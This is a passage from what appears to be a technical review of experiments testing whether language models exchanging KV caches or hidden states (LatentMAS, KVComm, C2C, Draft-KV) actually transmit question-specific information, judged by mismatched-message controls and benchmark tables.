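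With Qwen3-8B as sender and receiver, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it was given the right cache. When the sender had instead read four statements that had the same format but couldn't be used to answer the question, the receiver got 126, 122 and 117 right. The table gives average percentages for three of the five models tested. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B behaved much like Qwen3-8B.

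| Model used as sender and receiver | Right cache | Irrelevant facts | Mismatched cache | Zeroed cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| phi-4 | 99.9 | 23.5 | 12.9 | 0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 0 |

Qwen3-8B's errors are strong evidence that it used the message. When the cache was mismatched, it did worse than guessing because it answered from the wrong list. Between 64% and 65% of its answers would have been right for the other question, compared with 21% to 23% when the cache held irrelevant facts.

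It is weaker evidence that the sender's latent reasoning contributed anything. A LatentMAS cache also covers the text the sender read, so the receiver could have taken the answer directly from that text. When Cheng and colleagues passed on only the most recent latent steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both matching and mismatched caches. This suggests that the right answers obtained with the full cache probably came from the stored prompt. However, only about a fifth of the outputs from the shortened cache contained a readable answer, so shortening it may have disrupted the receiver.

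### Questions the receiver can answer alone

The same swap had almost no effect on ordinary benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues ran 500 questions five times for each model and test. This table gives the average accuracy for two of the models, including a condition with no cache.

| Test and model | Right cache | Mismatched cache | Zeroed cache | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
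| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

A weak test can miss a large effect, so Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a preset limit. Their limit was 2.8 points in either direction, taken from LatentMAS's reported average gain over agents that exchange text. The data ruled out a larger pairing effect in all seven tests with Qwen3 models. Only one, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, showed a detectable advantage for the right cache, of 1.5 points. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, the right cache did about a point worse than the mismatched one on both tests, but the results varied too much to rule out an effect beyond the limit.

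The effect measured on MedQA depends on the choice of control. Zeroing the cache lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache about a different patient lowered the score by only 0.4. Of the 14.7 points, 3.7 were damage from the zeros, since the receiver did better with no cache than with a zeroed one. Another 10.6 came from having any real cache, even one about the wrong patient. Part of that 10.6-point gain came from better formatting. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could read, compared with 34 when the receiver had the right cache.

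Random caches reduced accuracy to below 2% in every run, so the contents of the cache certainly affected the receiver. In most cases, however, using a well-formed cache from a different question made no measurable difference.

This evidence is limited because every run used the same questions and the same mismatched pairs, so the equivalence test covers only the randomness in how the receiver writes its answers. The models may also have memorised the GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions, which came from the public training sets, and that would make a message less useful. However, a repeat on GSM8K's official test questions gave a similar result, with the right cache 0.6 points behind. Cheng and colleagues didn't test MATH-500, where Zhang and Emu found a pairing effect of 6.7 points for Qwen3-4B. The right message may well matter more on problems that the receiver often gets wrong.

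### Three systems on the same test

Private facts don't help the receiver if the channel can't carry them. Cheng and colleagues repeated the signal-word test on two more systems, KVComm and C2C, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver in both. KVComm sends only the cache layers that seem most important, here 11 of 36, from one copy of the model to another. For C2C, they used the translator its developers had released for sending from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. The table gives average percentages over three runs of 500 questions.

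| System | Right message | Mismatched | Irrelevant facts | Zeroed | Facts given as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 | 100 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 99.8 |
| C2C | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 99.8 |

KVComm conveyed some of the facts. The right message beat every control in every run, by 6 to 11 points, even though most of the cache was missing. Layer selection was tuned on questions of the same kind, which gave it an advantage.

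There was no sign that C2C conveyed any facts. Across three runs, the receiver answered 114, 114 and 117 questions correctly with the right message, and 104, 111 and 126 with a mismatched one. Zeroing the translator's output reduced accuracy to 6%, so that output clearly affected the receiver. Cheng and colleagues also tried writing the statements as a short paragraph, in case the list format was too unlike the translator's training text, and again found no detectable difference. Three runs are too few to prove that using the right message has no effect.

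This result is a weak objection to C2C, because C2C's training never required it to deliver a fact that the receiver hadn't read. C2C corrects a cache that the receiver has already computed from the same text, and *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also describes that cache as a requirement. Cheng and colleagues accept that their test doesn't show that C2C's published gains are spurious. They tested a single released translator, for a pair of models that C2C's developers had included only as one point in a graph.

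### The same control on shared questions

The defence doesn't explain what happened when both models read the same question, the setting C2C was built for. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the released translator from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B, a pair its developers had used in their own experiments.

| Test | Total gain from C2C, in points | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
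| OpenBookQA | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |

By this test, almost none of the gain depended on what the sender had computed about the question, although C2C's developers had concluded that this sender contributed something of its own. Wu and colleagues also averaged the translator's output over several mismatched messages, which leaves mainly the part that doesn't depend on the message. With this averaged output, the receiver kept 93% to 96% of its accuracy, but it would have answered many of the questions correctly without the translator. The averaged output preserved 73% to 86% of the gain itself.

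These figures come from a single translator and have no error margins, so Wu and colleagues trained four more C2C translators and tested each on five benchmarks. The 95% interval for the pairing effect included zero in 13 of the 20 cases, and the effect was at most a few points in the other seven.

They attribute this to C2C sending the wrong part of the sender's computation. It sends the prompt's cache, which the receiver already has in its own form. In their system, Draft-KV, the sender drafts an answer and passes only the draft's keys and values to the receiver. Both models stay frozen, while small linear maps convert the vectors and the receiver reads them through an extra attention step. With Qwen3-1.7B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, the pairing effect on ARC-Challenge was 45.9 points, but it fell to 0.2 when the same system sent the prompt's cache instead.

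### Which cross-family studies ran such controls?

Cheng and colleagues' C2C test pairs models from two generations of Qwen, made by the same developer, and the LatentMAS results all come from copies of one model. Wu and colleagues provide the clearest mismatched-message test between models from different developers, with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver. The table gives percentage accuracy. In the last two rows, each model had only half of the evidence.

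| Test | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Draft as text | Draft-KV, right message | Draft-KV, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 37.5 | 64.4 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 35.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 63.5 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 63.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.1 | 79.2 | 75.3 | 79.6 | 38.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.4 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 80.4 | 42.2 |
| C-EVAL, in Chinese | 41.8 | 43.2 | 42.8 | 47.3 | 41.2 |
| HotpotQA, split evidence | 32.3 | 27.7 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 14.2 |
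| 2WikiMultihopQA, split evidence | 26.5 | 22.2 | 22.0 | 25.7 | 17.0 |

The receiver clearly used content from the translated messages between these two families. On the five tests with shared questions, it scored about as well with a mismatched message as it did alone, so nearly all of the pairing effect comes from the matching message helping. That content may be quite simple, though, because on four of those tests the receiver scored within about a point of the sender, as it would if the message mainly conveyed which option the sender had chosen. Wu and colleagues argue that Draft-KV does more than relay the sender's choice, since on ARC-Challenge it correctly answered 24% of the questions the sender got wrong. But the translator had trained on ARC questions, which may account for some of those correct answers.

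With split evidence, the receiver did better with the right message than with a mismatched one, by 14 and 9 points, which shows that it used the message's content. But the message didn't improve its performance overall, since it did slightly better with no message than with the right one.

Wu and colleagues also trained a C2C translator for the same two models. On the four shared-question tests with reported scores, the receiver scored at most 2.8 points higher with the right message than with a mismatched one, and it scored lower with either than it did alone. Because C2C lowered accuracy for this pair, these results can't show where its gains come from in pairs where it raises accuracy.

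Other cross-family evidence is less direct. Cárdenas Piepereit's one success, from Qwen2 to Phi-3, did not recur when the states were mismatched. Vision Wormhole used mismatched texts to check how closely a message reproduced the receiver's internal state, not whether it improved the answers. Chen and colleagues' test from Mistral to Qwen3, which hid the question, is good evidence even without a mismatched message.

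The two audits disagree about Interlat, which sends last-layer hidden states. Cheng and colleagues say its developers used mismatched messages in both training and testing, but Zhang and Emu list it as having no such test. Liu and colleagues leave for future work the question of what XKV's messages transmit.
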